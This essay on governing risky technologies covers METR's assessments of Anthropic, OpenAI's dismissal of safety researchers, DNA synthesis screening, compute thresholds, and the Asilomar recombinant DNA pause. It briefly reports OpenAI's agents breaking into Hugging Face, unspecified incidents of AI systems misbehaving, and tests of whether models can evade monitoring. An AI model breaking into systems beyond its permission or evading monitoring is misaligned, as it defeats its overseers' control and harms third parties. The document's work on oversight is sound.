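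Anthropic's stated reason for the removals was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That is a fair reason, since publishing a company's best methods could increase the danger being assessed, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping them secret. A second assessor or a government agency could read the removed passages under the same confidentiality terms and state whether they support METR's conclusions. The methods would then stay protected, and readers would not have to rely on METR alone.

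The deeper look also produced a disagreement about Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If a company and its assessor can disagree about that when they have the same data, the threshold needs a clearer definition or an outside referee.

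Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR discloses that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those companies' employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Staff also move between AI companies and METR. Benton (2026) explains one such move in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, arguing that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety.

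Gyges is right about authority. A bank supervisor's power comes from the law, and a bank can't end the arrangement because it dislikes a finding. The argument about independence is weaker than it seems. Few people can judge these systems without having worked with the people who build them, and METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that personal ties haven't stopped it from criticizing the company. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the text. Rules on how soon former employees may assess their old employer would help, as would a second assessor with different personal ties.

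A more basic difficulty is that there may be little to audit yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that accountants check structured claims against settled standards. AI companies make few claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to escape human control. Cotra would rather see the evidence made public so that people can work out the standards. The removals from METR's November assessment show how hard it will be to publish that evidence.

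There is no public sign so far that METR's reviews have changed the direction of Anthropic's research, as opposed to the text of its reports. A run of incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems misbehaved did have an effect. Cotra notes that after these incidents both companies reported slowing one kind of training to improve safety, which no assessor had the power to order.

Anthropic has also not bound itself to stop on an assessor's advice. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the latest version of the company's safety policy abandons its earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. He may be right that a lone company gains little by stopping while its rivals continue, but the change leaves the decision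 entirely to the company.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside assessor also needs people inside who will answer questions. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then asked METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. By October 1, OpenAI had dismissed both, as well as Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

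OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and called it a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It did not publish the details, nor did it connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

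The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR, and adds, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says it had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking to the press concerns about the company's ability to monitor its newest model. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to cut back METR's access.

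Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. Employers often keep quiet about why they dismissed someone, so OpenAI's silence proves little. The researchers have an obvious interest in being believed, but parts of their account are specific enough to check. For example, records could show whether Wang made the request to the IT department, and METR knows what Korbak sent it.

The dispute damages outside assessment whichever side is right. If OpenAI is right, it could not trust METR's main technical contact with its secrets, while Korbak's account would mean that the company can punish an employee for helping an assessor it invited. Either way, the remaining staff have learned that talking to METR is risky but not what they can safely share, so careful people will tell it less.

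A company that wants assessors to learn about its work could fix much of this with little effort. It could give each contact a written list of what they may share, and let the contact and the assessor settle doubtful cases with a named official before sharing anything. If it later dismisses that contact, it could give written reasons to someone who doesn't report to the managers involved, such as an independent director, and let the assessor speak to that person too. A law could require the same of companies that are unwilling to do this voluntarily.

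## Screening DNA orders before the worst uses are possible

Assessors who work inside a laboratory see only what their hosts allow. Biosecurity specialists have tried a different approach with synthetic DNA, checking orders at the companies that make it. This relies on a chokepoint, a step or supplier that nearly every user of a technology needs.

### Why gene synthesis became a chokepoint

Anyone who wanted a dangerous virus once had to obtain a sample, so governments could concentrate on guarding samples. That was no longer enough after scientists made poliovirus from its published sequence in 2002, because people with the right skills could start from DNA ordered from a company.

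Most biologists buy this DNA because specialised companies make it more cheaply and accurately than an ordinary laboratory can. There are far fewer of these companies than customers. Each order gives the company the full sequence before it makes anything, so it knows more about how its product could be used than a glassware seller does.

In outline, screening works like this:

1. The company checks who the customer is and whether they have a plausible reason to place the order.
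2. Software compares the order with sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
3. If the software finds a match, or the customer seems doubtful, a trained employee reviews the order and then fills it, refuses it or reports it.

The checks can also continue after the sale. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes guidance that customers who pass on a sequence of concern should verify the recipient and keep a record.

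Human review is the expensive part of screening. Dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives, so a sequence that matches one is often harmless, and vaccine researchers have good reasons to order sequences that are dangerous. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year and its software flags 1 percent of them. If one customer a decade had bad intentions, reviewers would clear about 10,000 legitimate orders for each malicious one.

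### From a list of options to a federal rule

In 2006 an advisory board to the US government recommended common standards for screening DNA orders. The next year a study by the J. Craig Venter Institute, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies set out 17 options for governing DNA synthesis, such as requiring companies to screen orders or requiring owners of DNA-making machines to have a licence. The study compared the options by how much they would improve security and how much they would burden research, but did not recommend a particular package.

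Industry acted before the government did. In 2009 five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol, which Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron's *Sequence Screening* describes as covering both the sequences and the customers who order them. Compulsion came much later:

| Year | Measure | Who has to comply | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Consortium protocol | Member companies, by their own choice | None in law |
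| 2010 | US guidance on double-stranded DNA | Nobody | None |
| 2023 | Revised US guidance on all synthetic DNA and RNA | Nobody | None |
| 2024 | White House framework | Buyers with federal life-science funding | Funding at risk, but suppliers vouched for themselves |
| 2026 | National policy | Buyers with federal life-science funding, and suppliers who want to sell to them | Loss of funding, and up to five years without any more |

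*Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (HHS, 2009), the US health department's draft of the 2010 guidance, had the stated aim of reducing the risk that people with ill intent would exploit commercial DNA synthesis. By 2023 the guidance had fallen behind the technology. The Federal Register notice of the revision (2023) explains that biologists could now convert one type of nucleic acid into another, so covering only double-stranded DNA made little sense. Machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench had also become more common.

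In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) said that scientists with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed its screening framework. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) presented screening as a targeted way to reduce the misuse of biotechnology that relies on AI. But on May 5, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The agencies missed that deadline by 15 months.

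The replacement appeared on November 5, 2026, and takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes its requirements. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders to federal authorities, and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers and screening software by trying to get past them. One researcher's violation can count against their whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to check what their staff buy.

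The policy is stricter than anything before it, but it is an executive policy, so a later president can change it. NIST's duties depend on available funding. The policy calls for a review at least every four years, which fits the "prudent vigilance" that the presidential bioethics commission recommended in 2010.

Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules may spread screening faster than diplomacy would. A foreign supplier that wants to sell to federally funded American scientists will have to meet the American standard, and may find it simplest to screen all its customers.

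### How much of the market screens?

The consortium has long said that its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, which is the industry's own estimate. A few large members could hold most of that capacity while many small suppliers screen nobody, and a person trying to avoid screening needs to find only one of those suppliers.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) use the same number for a more demanding goal. Their organisation, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, wants more than 80 percent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or desktop machines for making it to screen both orders and customers by 2030. It also wants 90 percent of providers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests.

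Another of their goals makes coverage harder to measure. They want criminals to be too unsure about which suppliers screen well to easily pick a weak one. That is sensible, but it means nobody should publish a full list of results, and outsiders will have to trust whoever holds them. NIST could publish the overall pass rate without naming the companies that failed.

### Did screening succeed?

Screening is one of the early efforts to govern synthetic biology that most plausibly changed what people did. Suppliers hired staff to check orders that they would otherwise have filled without question. Screening changed much less for researchers, most of whom could still buy what they needed.

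Companies also began screening DNA orders while the danger was still mostly hypothetical. Skilled teams could already make some viruses from published sequences. But the worst use, in which someone with little training makes a pandemic pathogen, was not feasible in 2009 and apparently still wasn't in 2025, when few novices in a large trial completed the laboratory tasks.

It's harder to know whether the companies would have screened orders anyway. Each had its own reason to be careful, since supplying a bioterrorist would probably ruin it, and the consortium agreed on its protocol before the government had finished its guidance. But some suppliers outside the consortium did not screen, although they had the same guidance and faced the same risk. This suggests that the joint commitment had some effect, though the companies that joined may have been more careful to begin with.

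The commitment has lasted 17 years, even as DNA became much cheaper and reviewers' salaries became a larger share of the cost of an order. But in 2023, MIT researchers, with the FBI's approval, placed disguised orders for parts of a historical pandemic virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled them. Screening at that time was probably better at stopping careless or impulsive people than skilled ones. No one is known to have carried out an attack with ordered DNA, but such attacks were unlikely anyway, so this is weak evidence that screening works.

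### Where the checks fall short

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for checks. The 2026 policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible companies have had to compete against companies that don't screen. The voluntary reporting programme for nanomaterials had the same free-rider problem.

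Large American synthesis companies have therefore endorsed legislation to require screening across the US market. It would cost them little, because they already screen, and would raise their competitors' costs, so it would serve their commercial interest as well as public safety. The heads of the major AI laboratories and critics of AI both support an open letter, reposted by HEAL Security, that also asks lawmakers to make screening compulsory. Bills are pending in both chambers of Congress.

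*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports what three American specialists think of the new policy. Drew Endy, who helped write the 2007 options study, thinks the move from voluntary to verified screening is real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but thinks some of its key wording is still vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy applies only in the United States and that biologists can alter existing organisms without ordering a gene. She would also spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would help against natural pandemics too.

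Desktop synthesizers are a more basic threat to the chokepoint, because a laboratory that owns one no longer has to order from a company. The 2026 policy therefore requires new synthesizers to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for working offline. But many older machines are already in laboratories, and Gronvall points out that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them. If regulators had required new machines to screen jobs when the 2007 study raised the subject, far fewer unscreened ones would be in use. AI-assisted design may also make lists of known dangerous sequences less complete, so NTI wants NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

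### Computing power as a chokepoint for AI

Many people who want to govern AI hope to use computing power in the same way. To train their strongest models, developers need large numbers of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. ASML of the Netherlands sells the only machines in commercial use that can print the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes most of those chips.

Ownership of the finished chips is more spread out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, but use much of it for cloud customers and recommendation systems. The five AI developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the total, so rules that applied only to them would leave most AI compute uncovered. Checks on chipmakers or large data centres would cover more.

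Asking the same questions about both chokepoints shows where the comparison fails:

| Question | Gene synthesis | AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Do nearly all users depend on it? | Most do, apart from owners of desktop machines | Yes, for training large models |
| Are there few suppliers? | Yes, with a fringe of small ones | Very few chipmakers, but many owners of chips |
| Can the supplier see what the customer is making? | Yes, the order is the sequence | Mostly not |
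| Does a dangerous user's need stay the same? | Yes | No, it shrinks every year |

The last row matters most. Poliovirus has about 7,500 letters of genetic code, and no discovery will let anyone make it with only 750. But researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable AI model with less compute. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

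### What Kaplan's figures mean for compute thresholds

Lawmakers have mostly decided which models a rule covers by the compute used in training, measured in basic arithmetic operations such as multiplying two numbers. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets the threshold at 10²⁶. Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will take, but nobody can test what the model can do until it exists.

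On December 4, 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress (getting more out of the same compute) had dominated recent gains in capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That count includes the later stages of training, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Most of the year's Claude models therefore did not meet California's definition of a frontier model.

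xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, and Epoch projected that about 30 such models would soon follow. But Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outside estimates of training compute have long been too high. If so, regulators can't rely on them to tell who has crossed a threshold, and need the developer's records or measurements from the data centre.

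In a reply to backslashN, another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, guesses that Anthropic's strongest models did exceed 10²⁶, which would be consistent with Kaplan's statement because "most" allows exceptions. If so, the threshold still covers the first model to reach a new level of capability, but not the models that reach the same level soon afterwards with less compute.

How long a threshold will last depends on how quickly algorithms improve, which is uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of threefold a year, based on models from 2012 to 2023. Its own estimate, based on models from 2023 to 2025, is 16-fold to 60-fold a year. The higher range measures how quickly developers can match a capability level that somebody has already reached, which is the relevant rate for a threshold.

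Suppose a capability first takes 10²⁶ operations. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. If developers get 40 percent of that speed in practice, they need about 29,000 of these chips for a training run of 100 days. Three years later they would need far fewer:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after three years | H100 chips for a 100-day run |
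|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | About 1,100 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²³ | About 135 |
| 16-fold | 2.4 × 10²² | About 7 |

The fastest rate may well not last three years. Even at the middle rate, inspectors would have to look for 135 chips instead of 29,000. A government can find a data centre with 29,000 chips by its electricity use, but 135 would fit in an ordinary server room. A cluster that small would let a user avoid the chokepoint, as a desktop DNA synthesizer would.

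A government could keep lowering the threshold, but at the sixfold rate it would fall from 10²⁶ to below 10²⁴ within three years and cover more and more harmless models. A fixed threshold is still useful as an early notice, because the first developers to reach a new capability usually need the most compute, but it is a poor way to stop others from following. An international agreement that relied on monitoring large clusters would therefore gain a few years at best, unless it also slowed the spread of better training methods.

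Compute is also needed to run models after they're trained. Somebody who trains a capable model on 135 chips can't run a million copies of it on them. The amount of compute in a country or company will continue to limit how much work its AI systems can do, including research on better AI, even if it's a poor indicator of how capable each system is.

### Other things to measure

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects the effect of better algorithms. However, Faisal reports that three OpenAI models with nearly the same loss, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss but scored only 137. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the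 more capable o3. Kaplan prefers to combine a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Others would restrict the compute that companies use for research instead of the size of any one training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to the product of research labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, halving a company's research compute without changing its labour would slow progress by about 27 percent, and cutting it to a tenth would do so by about 65 percent. The exponents are rough, but restricting research compute would slow algorithmic progress, which a threshold for single models barely affects.

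Such a rule needs a definition of research that makes AI more capable, and companies would have an incentive to describe that work as something else. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress, and they would ignore activities that use little compute. Their definition would serve roughly the same purpose as a list of sequences of concern in DNA screening. A DNA company can compare an order with the list before it makes anything, but a data centre's chips and power use look much the same whether researchers are testing a safety method or training a stronger model, so somebody would have to examine the work inside the company to apply the definition.

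## Pausing recombinant DNA research until rules existed

In the early 1970s, gene splicing was quickly becoming easy, and biologists had no check like the one that DNA companies now provide when they refuse suspicious orders. Some of the people who had developed the technique therefore asked everyone to stop using it for a while. As far as anyone knows, everyone did. People have cited the episode ever since as proof that scientists can restrain themselves before anything goes wrong.

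### From one experiment to a worldwide pause

The worry began with an experiment at Stanford University, where the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues had joined bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in animals. They planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State, one of the teachers, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and found that many were uneasy too. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he postponed the work because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe.

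In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference in New Hampshire about a much simpler way to join DNA from any two organisms. His audience saw at once how useful it would be, and began discussing the hazards that evening. The next morning they voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to investigate. The Academy turned to Berg, whose committee met in April 1974. By then other laboratories were requesting plasmids, the small loops of DNA that carry foreign genes into bacteria. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that some of these laboratories planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

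The committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* on July 26, 1974. It asked scientists throughout the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The letter asked scientists only to think carefully about a broader group of experiments, which put animal DNA into bacteria. David Baltimore later said that the argument against the broader group was more convoluted, and that pressing it would have made the whole letter harder to accept.

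The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. The organisers expected to lose a vote on their recommendations, so they tried to avoid one. On the last evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had asked Berg for a chance to speak, explained that researchers and their institutions could be liable if their organisms hurt anyone. This frightened people who had been ready to carry on as before. The next day the biologist Sydney Brenner insisted on a show of hands, and no more than five or six people opposed any part of the statement.

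### Matching containment to risk

The conference replaced the pause with a rule that each experiment should have as much containment as its estimated risk required. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of risk and a group of experiments that should wait:

| Risk | Main precautions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
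| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes a spray | Most DNA from fish, frogs and simpler organisms |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards, weakened bacteria | DNA from animal viruses; random pieces of mammal DNA |
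| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria | Extending drug resistance in the more virulent human pathogens |
| Too dangerous for now | None considered adequate | Toxin genes; DNA from highly dangerous pathogens; harmful products in cultures of more than 10 litres |

Mammal DNA ranked above frog DNA because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people.

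The scheme combined physical barriers with biological ones. Researchers would use bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory, for example because they needed a nutrient that is rare in nature. Researchers whose bacteria were less likely to survive outside could work with simpler physical barriers.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines and issued them on June 23, 1976. The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the lab. EK3 required tests in animals to confirm this.

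A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so even if only one in 100 million survived, pouring a litre down the sink would leave about 10,000 alive. Berg recalled that experienced microbiologists were appalled to see students pouring gallons of culture down the drain. The biological barrier was also weaker than people had thought. The Harvard geneticist George Church and his colleagues later found that crippled strains could live on nutrients from ordinary *E. coli* that had broken open, and ordinary *E. coli* is common in sewers.

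Sorting experiments into levels by risk was still clever, because people who disagreed about how dangerous an experiment was could often agree that it was riskier than another. New evidence could move an experiment up or down a level without reopening the argument over whether to allow the research. And anyone who wanted to do a restricted experiment had a reason to develop safer bacteria. But the levels were only as good as the risk estimates behind them, and the statement called estimating the risks "difficult and intuitive at first".

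### How the rules loosened

The statement had recommended starting strictly and adjusting as knowledge improved. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, and Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, record how quickly that happened:

- December 1978: NIH lowered the required containment for most experiments, exempted the safest, and added a procedure for further changes.
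- January 1980: It relaxed the rules for many experiments with K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that about 80 percent of studies used.
- July 1981: It exempted K-12 experiments.
- April 1982: It simplified the guidelines again, but kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. Baltimore and a colleague had proposed a voluntary code instead.

By 1983, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated harm. Containment might have prevented harm, so this record alone could not show that containment was unnecessary. NIH's risk experiments and a 1977 workshop provided more direct evidence. Experts at the workshop concluded that E. coli K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.

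Congress never passed a law on the subject. Members introduced 16 bills in 1977 alone, but none reached the floor of either chamber. Fixed legal requirements would probably have been much slower to relax.

### Is the popular story true?

Katja Grace, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examined the episode because people often cite it as a precedent for work on AI risk. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) draws on published histories and interviews with Berg, Baltimore and Church. She finds the story partly true.

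Researchers could already do the experiments, though the harm was still speculative. Baltimore told Grace that the conference spent little time on dangers more than five years away. Nobody seems to have foreseen the easy method of splicing, so nobody had prepared for it. Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for acting promptly on an undemonstrated danger, but a poor one for preparing years ahead. Of the four questions for judging success, it does worst on whether people acted before the capability existed. The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria in 2024 acted much further ahead of the capability.

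Berg and other participants say that scientists universally observed the pause, although nobody enforced it and many disliked it. They had an interest in saying so, but Grace found no known violation. Scientists broke the later guidelines at least once. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco discovered that they had accidentally done so by cloning a rat insulin gene in a plasmid that had only provisional approval. Companies did not have to follow the guidelines but generally did. Berg thought companies were more careful than almost any university, because neighbours who learned that a company was ignoring the rules might have shut it down.

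The pause almost certainly changed what people did. The requests for plasmids show that laboratories were preparing some of the experiments it covered, which is much better evidence than we have for most governance efforts.

The pause lasted only seven months, but Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, said his experiments were delayed for a couple of years, during which he thought about regulations instead of science. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, estimated that he spent a third to a half of his working time on the controversy between 1976 and 1978. The field as a whole recovered quickly. Human insulin made by engineered bacteria entered clinical trials in 1980, five years after Asilomar.

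The dangers turned out to be close to non-existent, so there is no sign that the pause prevented a disaster. It did improve ordinary laboratory safety, because many of the biochemists entering the field had never handled dangerous microbes and the guidelines forced them to learn how.

Grace thinks that if the danger had been real, the precautions would have helped somewhat, depending on the kind of danger. Suppose an organism would escape about once a month, and better procedures halve the rate. If it causes a brief stomach ache, the procedures prevent half the harm. If a single escape would destroy civilisation, they delay the end by about a month. Making accidents rarer does almost nothing to solve the second problem, and the only adequate choice may be not to make the organism. Grace is not sure the scientists would have made that choice for a large part of their field, since some of them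 believed that nobody should ever restrict research.

### Criticisms and replies

The people who set the agenda had the most to gain from resuming the work. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, complained that the conference included few experts in public health and nobody representing environmental interests. Berg noticed that scientists readily saw risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. Many scientists also wanted to keep the government out. The organisers refused to publish one working group's full report because it might have looked like a minority view. But Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new method with Boyer, said that people who opposed restrictions had been afraid to speak. If so, the show of hands overstated how much the participants agreed.

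Defenders reply that only specialists could judge the experiments, and that the meeting wasn't secret because journalists were there. Cambridge, Massachusetts, provided a better answer in 1976, when the city council held up the riskier work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a citizens' board studied it. The board included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The scientists were self-interested, but outsiders evidently did not find their rules unreasonable. NIH's own advisory committee, which at first had only scientists, later had to include at least six members with expertise in areas such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

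The conference also excluded deliberate misuse and the ethics of altering human beings, as Baltimore announced at the opening session. He and Berg later argued that the participants had no control over germ warfare and no special authority on ethics, and that they could reach agreement only because they kept to scientific questions. That is a persuasive reason to narrow a four-day meeting, but someone still had to address the excluded subjects. In June 1982 the NIH committee decided against adding a ban on using recombinant DNA for biological weapons, reasoning that the 1972 treaty against such weapons already covered it. The Soviet Union had signed that treaty, but after the country collapsed, the world learned that Soviet scientists had used recombinant DNA to develop weapons anyway. An NIH rule could not have stopped them, but the committee's confidence in the treaty was misplaced.

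Another gap appeared as the technology spread. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* points out that the thinking of 1975 equated containment with safety, an approach that gives little guidance for crops or microbes intended for release.

Finally, Watson and others say the fear was excessive. Watson had signed the 1974 letter but soon opposed any restriction. There were some good arguments at the time that the research was safe. In September 1974 the Harvard physiologist Bernard Davis wrote to Berg that bacteria must often pick up foreign DNA in nature, and that if the new combinations had an advantage they would already be widespread. Davis was largely right. Berg answers that the scientists had no data and made the prudent choice. I find his reply convincing mainly because the mistake did little harm. The pause was short, covered few experiments and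 gave way to rules that people could relax. The same uncertainty would not have justified stopping the whole field for twenty years.

### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

The physicist Leo Szilard had tried something similar 35 years earlier, with military rivals involved. He patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, when hardly any other scientist took the idea seriously. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* describes how he asked Britain's War Office to take the patent and keep it secret. The War Office declined, but the Admiralty accepted in 1936.

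The discovery of nuclear fission in late 1938 made a chain reaction look much more likely. *The Intellectual Migration* includes Szilard's account of writing to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris on February 2, 1939. If fission turned out to release neutrons, which could split further atoms, Szilard wanted physicists in Britain, France and America to discuss it privately and publish nothing. By March, teams in New York and Paris had found such neutrons. The New York physicists sent their papers to a journal to establish priority but asked the editor to delay publication. Joliot-Curie declined to withhold his.

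MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's companion study of Szilard, concludes that Joliot-Curie's publication led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. The publication may only have hastened them, since two teams had made the same discovery within weeks. Szilard had more success in 1940, when many American physicists and editors agreed to withhold results. But Soviet physicists noticed that well-known names had vanished from the journals and guessed why. Grace's study finds that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, though this may have mattered little, because Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

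Secrecy is more fragile than a pause because one laboratory's refusal can ruin it. If ten laboratories each have a 90 percent chance of keeping a secret, all ten will keep it only about 35 percent of the time. But if nine of ten laboratories pause a dangerous experiment, they still remove most of the risk of an accident.

Military rivalry also changes what people ask for. Berg asked everyone to stop, including himself, while Szilard wanted research to continue on his own side. In 1939, he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build atomic bombs and suggested that America pursue them. Safety evidence later settled the worry about K-12, but it could not have settled Szilard's, because he feared what an enemy would do with a working bomb. A government with that fear has a reason to speed up when its rival pauses.

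### What made the pause hold

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six roughly comparable cases, including Szilard's and Asilomar. It suggests that self-governance is more likely in a small field with an obvious risk, a government that might step in, and support from eminent scientists and gatekeepers such as journals. The recombinant DNA pause had all of these and several other advantages:

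- The request was narrow. It named particular experiments, and a meeting within months would reconsider it.
- The people asking were leaders of the field who were giving up experiments of their own.
- The danger was immediate, and laboratory workers would be among the first victims.
- Researchers feared lawsuits and legislation if they did nothing.
- NIH provided upwards of 90 percent of research money, by Baltimore's estimate, so it could enforce the guidelines that followed.
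- Few companies had much at stake yet. Berg believed that Congress lost interest in banning the research once the biotechnology company Genentech sold shares to the public.
- Weakened bacteria and better laboratories offered a way to resume.

One case can't show which of these were essential, but NIH's money wasn't needed for the first seven months, when social pressure was enough. It probably mattered more later, when researchers had to follow inconvenient rules for years.

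### The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, invited AI researchers, company leaders and scholars to the same conference centre. They agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 percent of the participants. Like the 1974 letter, the principles were signed by eminent people in the field, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI.

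The principles had few of the recombinant DNA effort's other advantages. One principle says that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but it lists no experiments to postpone. Another calls for "strict safety and control measures" on systems that improve or copy themselves without specifying them, whereas the 1976 guidelines specified physical measures such as airlocks. The principles also created no committee to interpret or revise them, and no dominant funder could withhold money from a laboratory that ignored them. California's legislature endorsed them in 2018, but its resolution imposed no requirements.

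The circumstances were less favourable too. Companies already expected large profits from AI, and governments wanted it for military use. The most serious dangers the principles addressed seemed distant in 2017, so researchers had little reason to fear for their own safety or expect a lawsuit. A company could sign the principles without changing its plans, so its signature is very weak evidence of restraint.

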